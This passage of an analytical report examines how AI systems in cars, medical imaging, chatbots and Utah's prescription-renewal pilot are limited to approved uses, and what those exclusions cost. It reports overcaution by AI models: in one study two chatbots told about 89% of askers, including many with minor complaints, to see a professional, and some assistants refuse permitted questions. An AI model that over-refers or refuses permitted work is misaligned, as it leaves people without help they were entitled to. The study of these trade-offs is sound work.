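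Unlike the board, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, can force changes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars over concerns that Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse. It updated the software to add more prominent warnings and extra checks, including for use away from controlled-access highways. Drivers could still turn the system on off those highways. In April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

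Ford and General Motors allow hands-free driving only on highways they have mapped. This is a much firmer barrier than a warning, but it controls only where the car is. In early 2024, two Fords using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at night on highways where Ford allowed its use, killing three people. Ford also needed to limit BlueCruise's use at high speed or in the dark, or to make the system able to recognise a stopped car in time.

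A software update can widen a system's domain. Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reported in December 2026 that Ford had recently enabled hands-free driving while towing on its 2027 F-150 pickup. Drivers had by then covered a billion hands-free miles in five years. Those miles provide very little evidence of competence at towing, because the system had not previously allowed trailers, which lengthen the braking distance.

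### When a car leaves its domain

Handover is dangerous because the person taking over may not have been paying attention. Under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which the United States does not apply, the system keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car brings itself to a controlled stop.

Waymo, which runs the best-known US driverless taxi service, prevents most departures from its domain by refusing trips that end outside its mapped area. If the weather or the road becomes unsuitable during a trip, there is no driver to take over, so the car has to find a safe place to stop, and remote staff can advise it. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sought confirmation from remote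 staff, and so many requests arrived at once that cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

Hospitals should expect the same problem. If a scanner update makes thousands of images look unfamiliar to the software, it will pass all of them to radiologists in the same week. A developer who plans for the average number of deferrals will have too few people on the worst day. Deferred cases also need an equivalent of the ten-second rule. For a suspected stroke, the system should page a second doctor if the first has not opened the case within a few minutes.

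### Stroke software used beyond its purpose

Some misuse happens after the software has worked as designed. Several products analyse brain scans for signs of a large vessel occlusion, which is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. They move suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. They do not diagnose, and a radiologist still needs to read every scan.

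In April 2022 the FDA warned that some clinicians might not know this. Its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), told them that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage, and that some products had not been designed or tested to check every artery in the brain. Relying on the software for a diagnosis could lead to injury or death. The letter does not report how often this had happened. In July 2023 the agency added a new study of how the products perform in practice and left its advice unchanged.

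None of the eligibility checks in the table would have prevented this, because the patient, the scanner and the hospital could all be within the domain. The error lies in what a doctor concludes from the absence of a flag. Suppose a product flags 90 of the 100 blockages in 1,000 scans. The ten missed patients lose little if radiologists still read every scan promptly, but they may not be treated in time if doctors take the absence of a flag as an all-clear. The software could help by showing "not yet read by a radiologist" on every scan without a flag. A hospital could also check whether radiologists have started taking longer to read those scans.

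Clinicians are free to use this software off-label too, as BioWorld noted in its report on the warning. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 law review note, argues that the FDA has neglected off-label use of AI and that non-binding guidance is too weak a response. The stroke letter shows that the agency has not ignored the problem entirely. But like the cisapride letter, it is only a letter to health professionals, and hospitals would be unwise to expect it to achieve much more unless they change the software or the routine around it.

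### What to monitor and when to suspend

A hospital first needs to know how much of its use falls outside the domain. The product's log isn't enough to measure this, because a patient wrongly recorded as "not pregnant" also looks eligible there. Someone has to compare a random sample of uses with an independent source, as Cyrulnik and colleagues did with medical charts. If an auditor checks 200 random uses and finds none outside the domain, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%. The cisapride studies also suggest counting both patients and uses, since a few patients may account for most of the misuse.

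The override rate is useful only together with the reasons for the overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of them, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, check the chart or talk to the patient first. Those reasons are sensible, so a high override rate may mean that the rule is too broad, and a reviewer should read a sample of the cases before tightening the rule. A rate near zero can also be misleading, because staff who have learned which entry avoids the block never need to override it.

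Hospitals should set the conditions for suspension before anyone depends on the system. Suppose a hospital will tolerate out-of-domain use in at most 5% of cases. In an audit of 200 uses, it would need to find 16 violations, or 8%, to show with 95% confidence that the true share is above the limit. Waiting for that much proof makes sense before withdrawing a useful tool permanently, but not before pausing it. The hospital might reasonably investigate at 11 violations, pause the software at the affected site at 16, and pause it at once after a single serious injury from out-of-domain use. It should also stop the software after a new camera, a changed referral rule or a run of unanswered handovers, until someone has checked the software.

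Cisapride had no public threshold of this kind, and general sales continued for seven years. California acted faster with Cruise. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented information about its vehicles' safety. A regulator needs its own access to a company's logs, because a suspension rule that relies on the company's reports can fail if those reports are inaccurate.

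Patients also need another way to get care during a suspension. When iPLEDGE's platform failed, people had no other legal way to get isotretinoin. If a clinic screens 40 patients a day with software and pauses it for two working weeks, 400 people will be waiting for an appointment with a specialist. The clinic should arrange enough specialist appointments before the pause, even if this uses up part of the savings from the software.

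## Restricting general-purpose chatbots by subject and by user

A general-purpose chatbot can explain a blood test, draft a complaint to a landlord and help a 14-year-old with algebra, but its developer has tested only a small part of what people ask it to do. The developer can block only the uses on a forbidden list, or allow only the uses on an approved list.

### What happens to a use nobody thought of

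Suppose people put a model to 1,000 different uses, and it does 20 of them badly enough to hurt someone. The developer has tested 300 uses and found 6 of the 20. If it forbids only those 6, the other 14 harmful uses stay open. If it allows only the 294 uses that passed, it blocks all 20 harmful uses but also 686 harmless, untested ones. The right choice depends on how much harm the 14 could do. Forbidding the 6 is probably enough for a model that suggests recipes, but it is a poor choice for a model that adjusts insulin.

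OpenAI began with something closer to a list of approved uses. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), its 2021 guidelines named both uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed, and in 2022 it had a process for reviewing applications. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. Case-by-case approval probably would not have been workable for a product that millions of people use for any purpose they choose.

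Some permissions still depend on who the user is. National security and law enforcement customers need OpenAI's permission, and any exception it grants to its other rules covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes programmes that let people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A verified laboratory may therefore get an answer to a request that the model would block for an anonymous user.

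### What the developers forbid or put conditions on

Anthropic's revised policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents. OpenAI's took effect on November 20.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Nobody may offer a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. High-stakes medical actions need human review. | A qualified person must review a diagnosis, a treatment recommendation or a reading of someone's test results before the patient gets it. |
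| Law | The rule on licensed advice applies, and high-stakes legal actions need human review. | A qualified person must review advice on someone's rights or case, and documents for them to sign or file. |
| Finance | High-stakes decisions on money, credit and insurance need human review. | A qualified person must review personal investment and tax advice, and decisions on credit and insurance. |
| Under-18s | Bans include sexual or violent roleplay, unhealthy dieting advice and dangerous challenges. | Bans cover sexual content and grooming. Products for minors must follow extra guidelines. |

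Anthropic also requires that the person affected be told that AI produced the advice or decision. General information is exempt, so a health website can use the model to explain how statins work but needs a reviewer if it uses the model to advise a particular reader to start taking one.

These rules restrict the people who build on the models more than the models themselves. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rule prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, pointed out that ChatGPT would still answer medical and legal questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents the 2025 wording mainly as a way to shift responsibility to users. The 2026 wording is narrower and covers tools that advise "others".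 A woman who asks ChatGPT about her own rash gets an answer, while a company that sells the same answer to patients needs a clinician.

The companies' rules also differ on unforeseen uses. OpenAI requires human review for any step that materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, and lists sectors only as examples. Anthropic requires review in eleven defined areas. A serious decision outside those areas would need review under OpenAI's rule but might not under Anthropic's. However, a developer can tell much more easily from Anthropic's list whether it has to hire a reviewer.

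Anthropic makes one exception. Where the law allows, a model may, without human review, pay an insurance claim or approve treatment that a clinician has ordered. Refusals and partial approvals still require review. A wrong refusal is the more serious error because it can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Anthropic's 2025 update limited its requirements to consumer-facing uses, but the current text also covers decisions about employees and job applicants.

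Companies' descriptions of their health products work a little like the indication on a drug label. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, describing it as a support for medical care that was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Under that description, the user has to notice when an explanation of her test results has turned into a diagnosis. Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, told the state that its system could potentially handle "a significant share of routine care".

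### Disclaimers that disappeared

A usage policy works only if people follow it, so it matters whether the models themselves observe any limits. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) studied a mild limit, the disclaimer that the model is not a doctor and that its answer does not replace medical advice. They submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays, 500 skin images and 500 medical questions three times each to models released between 2022 and 2025.

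The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% among 2022 models to 0.97% among 2025 models. The only 2022 model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the yearly averages partly reflect which companies were in the sample. Comparisons within one company are more convincing. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o added one to 11.7% of its mammogram readings, the August version to 1.7% and the November version to none. A clinic that had checked the May version and relied on its disclaimers would have lost them within six months, even though the product name stayed the same.

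Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks wrong, because the rates they list for that year's four models average about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash still put a disclaimer on 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, while the other three models had almost none. The decline is therefore real for most of the models, but smaller overall than the abstract says.

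Disclaimers were also rare where a wrong answer could do direct harm. Across all years, they appeared in 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, compared with 12.6% for mental health. Models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (correlation of −0.64). Developers may have dropped the warnings because the models had improved, though the study can't show why the warnings disappeared.

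Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and models still gave that advice after they had stopped saying that they were not doctors. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 real questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms. In 97% of the 908 answers, the models advised the person to consult a professional, in some cases only if the symptoms persisted or got worse. All four models referred people more firmly when the case was more urgent.

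Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 told too many people to see a professional. Human raters judged that 77 of the 227 questions were suitable for self-care or could wait, but each model gave this advice without conditions in 89% of its answers, or about 202. Even if all 150 more serious cases got such advice, about 52 of the 77 minor ones must have got it too. A person told to see a doctor for a mosquito bite may ignore the same advice for chest pain, much as clinicians dismiss most of the drug alerts they get. The 89% figure depends on GPT-4o, which rated the answers and agreed only moderately with doctors on some of them.

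A model that adds a disclaimer or a referral still answers the question, so it has not abstained. The answers Reis and colleagues collected averaged between 215 and 785 words.

### Models that should decline and don't

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, tests whether models abstain from questions they should not simply answer, for example because nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise or an essential detail is missing. It combines 20 datasets of such questions. They tested 20 models, and larger ones did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A careful instruction helped but did not fix the problem. Later models may well do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is better at recognising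 questions it cannot answer.

A model confined to one subject has to decline questions it could answer. A pharmacy's assistant, for example, should discuss opening hours but refuse to write a poem or value a house. To judge such an assistant, the developer needs to measure how often it refuses permitted questions and how often it refuses off-topic ones. An assistant that refuses 1% of permitted questions and 15% of off-topic ones is pleasant to use, but it still answers most off-topic questions. One that refuses 30% and 99% is safe, but it turns away many customers with legitimate questions.

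*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 open-weight models kept to their assigned subjects when each played a series of single-purpose assistants. A model's score falls if it refuses permitted questions or accepts others. The best model scored about 80%, and the Llama 3 family about 24%. Reminding the model of its assigned purpose after the user's question raised one Llama model's score by 41 percentage points, which suggests that it had followed the original instruction only loosely. A separate program that checks the subject before the chatbot sees the question is a firmer barrier, provided that someone also measures how often it refuses permitted questions and accepts others.

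Anthropic does not trust the model at all with machinery, so it requires limits on speed, force or dose to be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model's output. There is no such requirement for advice, where a safe limit is much harder to express as a number.

### Laws on AI therapy and on minors

Several US states have laws that exclude AI from certain tasks. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Nevada had passed a similar ban two months earlier. Both laws apply even if a developer shows that its product works. They also depend on what counts as therapy, which is much harder to decide for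 a general-purpose chatbot that responds to someone describing a bad week but is never presented as a therapist.

California has set conditions on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. In October 2025, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He objected that the bill might amount to a total ban. Minors can easily get around the law that passed, because its duties towards them apply only when the operator knows their age, and a 13-year-old can enter a false date of birth.

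### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has done the opposite of Illinois by allowing AI to do one narrow medical task, refilling prescriptions, that the law would otherwise reserve for people. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived the legal requirements and that the FDA signalled it would not intervene. The pilot with Doctronic began in January 2026 and is the closest thing to a list of approved uses for a chatbot.

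The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a dose. A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the bottle or the old label.
2. The system checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a Utah-licensed clinician takes the case.
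3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can call one in.

The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including contraceptives and treatments for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and it excludes controlled substances. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says injectable drugs, stimulants for attention disorders and pain medicines are also excluded, but the list includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and several other pain medicines, so the pain exclusion probably refers to opioids. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new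 role for AI* that most of the drugs are low risk. A few are riskier, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm but can also disturb it.

Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that they check 5% to 10% a month. The agreement counts patients across the whole list of drugs, but JD Supra and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describe 250 reviews for each group of drugs, which would mean 2,250 advance reviews for the nine groups. Under the agreement's count, if requests were spread evenly over the list, the five drugs that prevent blood clots would get six or seven reviews in total before the AI could renew them without a doctor checking first.

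The early results are mixed. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. Doctors therefore objected to a renewal the AI recommended in six or seven of every 100 requests. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. According to *Healthcare AI*, slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risk. If so, the 91% agreement rate reflects how loosely doctors apply the guidelines as much as it reflects the software's performance. The state has removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation.

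Later figures suggest that the AI finishes far fewer cases than the 72% implies. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September, a coverage of at most 26%. The 72% and the 26% may count different things, since a patient who gives up at the identity check has made a request but never gets a recommendation. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

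On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The state replied the next day and kept the pilot going. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing health record, and the state's slides list improved requirements on records among the changes to the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

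A second pilot, Legion Health's, has firmer rules. Its AI renews some psychiatric medicines, but not antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. According to a Utah Department of Commerce summary, it must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. Doctors must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists the measures to track but sets no pass mark, and its AI's 91% match with doctors would have failed Legion's test. Legion's first threshold is still fairly loose, because it allows four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 96%.

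*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined by October 2026. The state mentions about 40 further proposals in its slides. Mello had warned that approving one narrow use would soon lead to many more.

A company with a state's permission to run such a service must also follow the model developer's policy. If it used OpenAI's models, it would need human review of high-stakes medical actions, or an exception. If it used Anthropic's, it would have to argue that a renewal only carries out a doctor's earlier decision, which Anthropic's policy exempts. That argument is weak if the AI also judges whether the drug is still working.

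### The case against strict limits

The best argument against strict limits is that some people have no clinician to go to, so a chatbot that refuses to answer and tells them to see their doctor gives them almost no help. Someone who can't renew her blood pressure prescription, for example, may stop taking the tablets. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic says that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of their area, and that some have none. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice.

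People who have no doctor have nobody to catch a chatbot's mistakes. Whether restricting the chatbot protects them depends on what they would do without it. Suppose 50 people who ask about a symptom have something serious, and 20 of them would seek care unprompted. A chatbot that gets 40 of them to a hospital does a great deal of good, even though it fails the other ten. One that reassures people too easily, so that only 15 go, does harm. Medical exam scores can't distinguish the two chatbots because they don't measure what people do with the answers. Comparing a chatbot with doctors is also the wrong baseline for people who don't have one.

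Nonalgorithmic accepts that a one-minute renewal is a real benefit to someone without a car or time off work, but asks what other purposes the slower process served. A doctor's office that gets a refill request may notice that the patient has missed a kidney test or hasn't been in for two years. The AI asks the patient about overdue tests, but it has to rely largely on her answer unless it can see her record. At least the cases it declines go to a doctor employed by the company, whereas an ordinary chatbot that refuses a question doesn't refer it to anyone.

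Restrictions also go out of date. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that developers could not use its models to build tweet generators, a rule that now seems outdated. The models Sharma and colleagues tested are several generations old, and a ban based on their mistakes in reading mammograms might keep people who need help from using a newer model that reads them much better. But the developer would still have to test the newer model on the excluded group or task.

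A deadline would address part of this problem. Utah limited its permission to 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and can end it at any time. Developers could also set a deadline for their restrictions, and commit to retesting the current model on each excluded use by then and publishing the results.

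## Calculating the efficiency that remains after exclusions

AI suppliers often advertise the share of cases their product can finish without a person. That share may count only the cases the system was allowed to take and managed to answer. A hospital still has to pay staff to handle the other cases, so it needs to work out how much of the advertised saving will be left.

### From a share of cases to a share of time

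Suppose a supplier reports that its software finishes 60% of the cases it answers without a human. At the buyer's hospital, exclusions leave 80% of cases eligible, and the software gives a result for 85% of those. The share of all cases that need no human is then

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.408

or about 41%. Out of 1,000 cases, the rest go to staff for different reasons:

| What happens to the case | Cases |
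| --- | --- |
| An exclusion applies | 200 |
| The software declines to answer | 120 |
| The software answers, but a person must act on the result | 272 |
| Nobody needs to do anything | 408 |

Each share has to be a share of the cases that passed the previous step. If the supplier's 60% were a share of all arriving cases, multiplying it by the other two shares would count the exclusions twice.

The 592 cases left for staff are probably harder than average. Suppose each takes 1.2 times as long as the average case did before the hospital bought the software. If the old workload was 1,000 units, the new one is 592 × 1.2, or about 710, and human time falls by 29%. Someone also has to check all 1,000 patients for exclusions. If a check takes 2% of the average case time, it adds 20 units and the saving drops to about 27%, less than half the headline figure. In general,

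saving = 1 − *h*(1 − *eca*) − *k*

where *e* is the eligible share, *c* is coverage among eligible cases, *a* is the share of answered cases that need no human, *h* is the relative length of the leftover cases and *k* is the cost of the eligibility check.

An *h* of 1.2 can occur without anyone working more slowly, because the software may take over the quicker cases. If the remaining cases took 1.2 times the average even before automation, the automated ones must have taken only 0.71 times the average. But *h* can rise further if staff have to repeat a photograph, read the software's report or call a patient back. With the other numbers unchanged, the saving disappears when *h* reaches about 1.66.

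The shares can also affect each other. Lifting an exclusion raises *e*, but it can lower *c* or *a* if the software often declines or flags the newly eligible cases.

### Eye screening without eye drops

IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, gave a result for 96.1% of people in its US trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 555 of 875 inpatients (63.4%) at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, got a result. The software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%) as impossible to analyse, and staff could not get a full set of photographs from the remaining 92 (10.5%).

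Much of the gap probably comes from how staff took the pictures in the two studies. The US trial allowed retakes and eye drops, and according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, the staff's four hours of training included how to improve a rejected image. In Karlsburg, nobody got eye drops, and staff could not retake a photograph once the software had rejected it. Hunfeld and colleagues chose these rules partly to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor on site.

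The patients differed too. The German study took any inpatient with diabetes who agreed to take part. Its patients were 8 to 92 years old, and some had already had laser treatment, so part of the group fell outside the US label. Staff also photographed 47 patients with a second make of camera, and 40% of those patients had no full set of images.

The two studies also count participants differently. The US figure of 96.1% leaves out 40 people whose expert readings were incomplete and whose eyes may have been hard to photograph. Even if the software had failed on all 40, its coverage in the US trial would have been 92%, still far above 63%. A clinic should expect coverage closer to the US figure if it plans to use eye drops and allow retakes, and closer to the German figure if it plans to do neither.

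Practice also helped. One medical student's share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a 196-day break. Staff at a small clinic that screens a few patients a month may never get past the early stage, when many images are unusable.

The patients without a result were older. Their average age was 61 if the software rejected their images and 64 if they had no full set, compared with 46 for patients who got a result. Pupils shrink and lenses cloud with age, and only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. Many of the patients without a result were also seriously ill. Of the 63 people with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of images. An eye doctor will probably need longer with these patients than with a 46-year-old with healthy eyes, which is a good reason to assume *h* is above 1.

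The software found no retinopathy or only mild disease in 403 of the 555 patients with a result. If only those 403 skip the eye doctor, the clinic avoids 73% of examinations among patients with a result, but 46% among all 875 patients.

A larger study from the same hospital, with overlapping dates, found nearly the same figure. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, modelled a service for 1,716 patients that refers everyone with more than mild disease and everyone without a result. Examinations would fall by 47.5%, leaving 900 patients for the eye doctors. Of these, 329 had a positive result and 571 had no result, so better photographs could save more examinations than a more accurate classifier.

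### Accuracy with and without the declined patients

Leaving out the patients a system gave no result for can make it look more accurate as well as more efficient. In Poschkamp and colleagues' study, 313 patients had moderate or severe retinopathy. IDx-DR gave a result for 183 of them and flagged 165, a sensitivity of 90.2%. If the other 130 count as missed, sensitivity falls to 52.7%.

The right figure depends on what the clinic does with patients who get no result. If it sends them home, 52.7% fairly describes the service. If it refers them all, 295 of the 313 (94%) reach an eye doctor, which is better than the software's own sensitivity, but the clinic has to pay for 571 examinations that the software was meant to avoid. The clinic therefore can't claim both the 90% sensitivity and the saving calculated from answered cases alone.

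Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, used the screening software IDx-DR on 1,350 patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne. Before calculating its accuracy, they removed 209 patients whose images the software had rejected. It cleared 795 of the remaining 1,141, and two specialists agreed with all of those results. Yet they write in the discussion that there were no false negatives "among the 1350 patients". If the 209 had retinopathy at the same rate as the others, about 23 of them had it, and the software detected none of those cases.

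The perfect record is also limited evidence, because only four of the 1,141 patients had more than mild retinopathy. Detecting all four puts the lower confidence bound on sensitivity at 47%. The software cleared 70% of the patients with a result, but 59% of all 1,350. The hospital had already excluded patients with known retinal disease or cloudy lenses from the programme, so the software would clear an even smaller share of all the hospital's diabetic patients.

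A bigger saving can also come from missing more disease. Poschkamp and colleagues ran a competing product, RetCAD, on the same photographs. RetCAD gives a continuous score, even for poor images, so a clinic can choose its own referral threshold.

| Software and setting | Reduction in eye examinations | Patients with moderate or severe disease whom the software cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IDx-DR | 47.5% | 18 |
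| RetCAD, maker's threshold | 78.5% | 80 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold | 55.4% | 15 |

A buyer who compared only the savings would pick the setting that missed the most patients. With the lower threshold, RetCAD saved more examinations than IDx-DR and missed slightly fewer patients. But the researchers chose that threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD will probably do a little worse with it on new patients. RetCAD's maker also provided the analyses free of charge.

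### When a declined case costs more than it used to

Google tested its eye-screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand, a country that had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. The *MIT Technology Review* article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for an answer. The software could, in principle, answer in under ten minutes.

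The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, though some nurses believed that the photographs showed healthy eyes and the trip was unnecessary. Nurses sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit rejected images, and slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

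A rejected image therefore took more of a specialist's time than it had under the old system, in which the specialist looked at the photograph without meeting the patient. Suppose that reading a photograph remotely takes a specialist two minutes and examining a patient in person takes ten. Without the software, 1,000 patients need 2,000 minutes of a specialist's time. If the software rejects the images of 200 patients and all of them need an appointment, those appointments also take 2,000 minutes, which cancels the saving even before counting the time spent on positive results.

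The clinics could have avoided most of this by sending rejected images to the remote specialist, as before. Some would still have been unreadable, but a person might have been able to read others. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), the study behind the article, relied on observation and interviews with nurses. It describes a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with limited resources could provide. Google's team later considered training nurses to use their own judgment on borderline images.

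The system saved time where conditions suited it. Beede told the magazine that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### Skin lesions that the software may not assess

In eye screening, poor photographs cause most of the losses. With DERM, a British system for assessing possible skin cancers, written exclusions remove a large share of cases before the software runs. If DERM classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the patient can leave the NHS urgent cancer pathway without seeing a dermatologist.

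Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) excludes patients under 18 from DERM. It also excludes lesions that are ulcerated, already biopsied, or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars, and those under nails, in the eyes, or on mucous membranes, palms or soles. Lesions too big for the magnifying lens used to be excluded. The current version of DERM can assess them from ordinary photographs, but the company expects this to produce more false alarms. The change therefore makes more lesions eligible but reduces the share of them that the software can clear.

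The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) reports that about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible in the company's own NHS data. In published studies, the share ranged from 15.6% to 27.4%. An outside group that reviewed the evidence for NICE suggested that automated use could roughly halve referrals "of eligible lesions" to a dermatologist.

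NICE's news release, *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, repeats the halving claim without limiting it to eligible lesions. If a dermatologist would otherwise look at every lesion, halving the work on the eligible 75% removes 37.5% of the total. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives a lower figure of around 30% for the cases DERM could discharge from the pathway.

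Results from Birmingham and West Suffolk were lower again. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covered 14,500 cases. DERM assessed 10,925 of them and marked 3,344 for discharge, which is 31% of those it assessed and 23% of the total. Some of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics.

A dermatologist working with the company then checked every proposed discharge and overturned 1,317 of them. The remaining 2,027 patients, 14% of the total, went home without a hospital dermatologist's review.

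Dermatologists did 9% more reviews with DERM and the extra check than they would have in ordinary *teledermatology*, in which a dermatologist judges the photographs remotely. Teledermatology would need one review for each of the 14,500 cases. With DERM and the extra check, the 1,317 overturned cases needed two, one from the company's dermatologist and one from the hospital's. The hospitals' dermatologists had less to do only because the company's did more. NICE puts the price of the company's check at £17 a case.

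Dropping the check would turn the 9% increase into a 23% reduction, so the case for DERM depends heavily on whether the check finds cancers. Thomas and colleagues found 12 cancers among the overturned cases under an older version of the software and none under a newer one. They concluded that hospitals could safely remove the check for low-risk lesions.

In a later study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England, starting in November 2024. Human reviewers found four cancers among lesions that DERM had classified as benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma, a more dangerous type. Earnshaw and colleagues think it may be too early to remove human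 review.

The AI, DERM, is credited with saving 274 appointments, or 22.3% of the 1,230 lesions. But DERM could not analyse the images of 208 lesions, and the numbers imply that human reviewers discharged 43 of those from the pictures alone. Subtracting those 43 reduces the saving to 231 appointments, or 19%. All 1,230 lesions had already passed the eligibility rules. If a quarter of this hospital's referrals were ineligible, the saving would be about 14% of all referrals, the same as in Birmingham and West Suffolk.

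Some patients will need human review even if hospitals drop it for everyone else. NICE and NHS England want a professional to check DERM's results for people with black or brown skin until there is more evidence, because the studies have included few such patients.

### Compared with what

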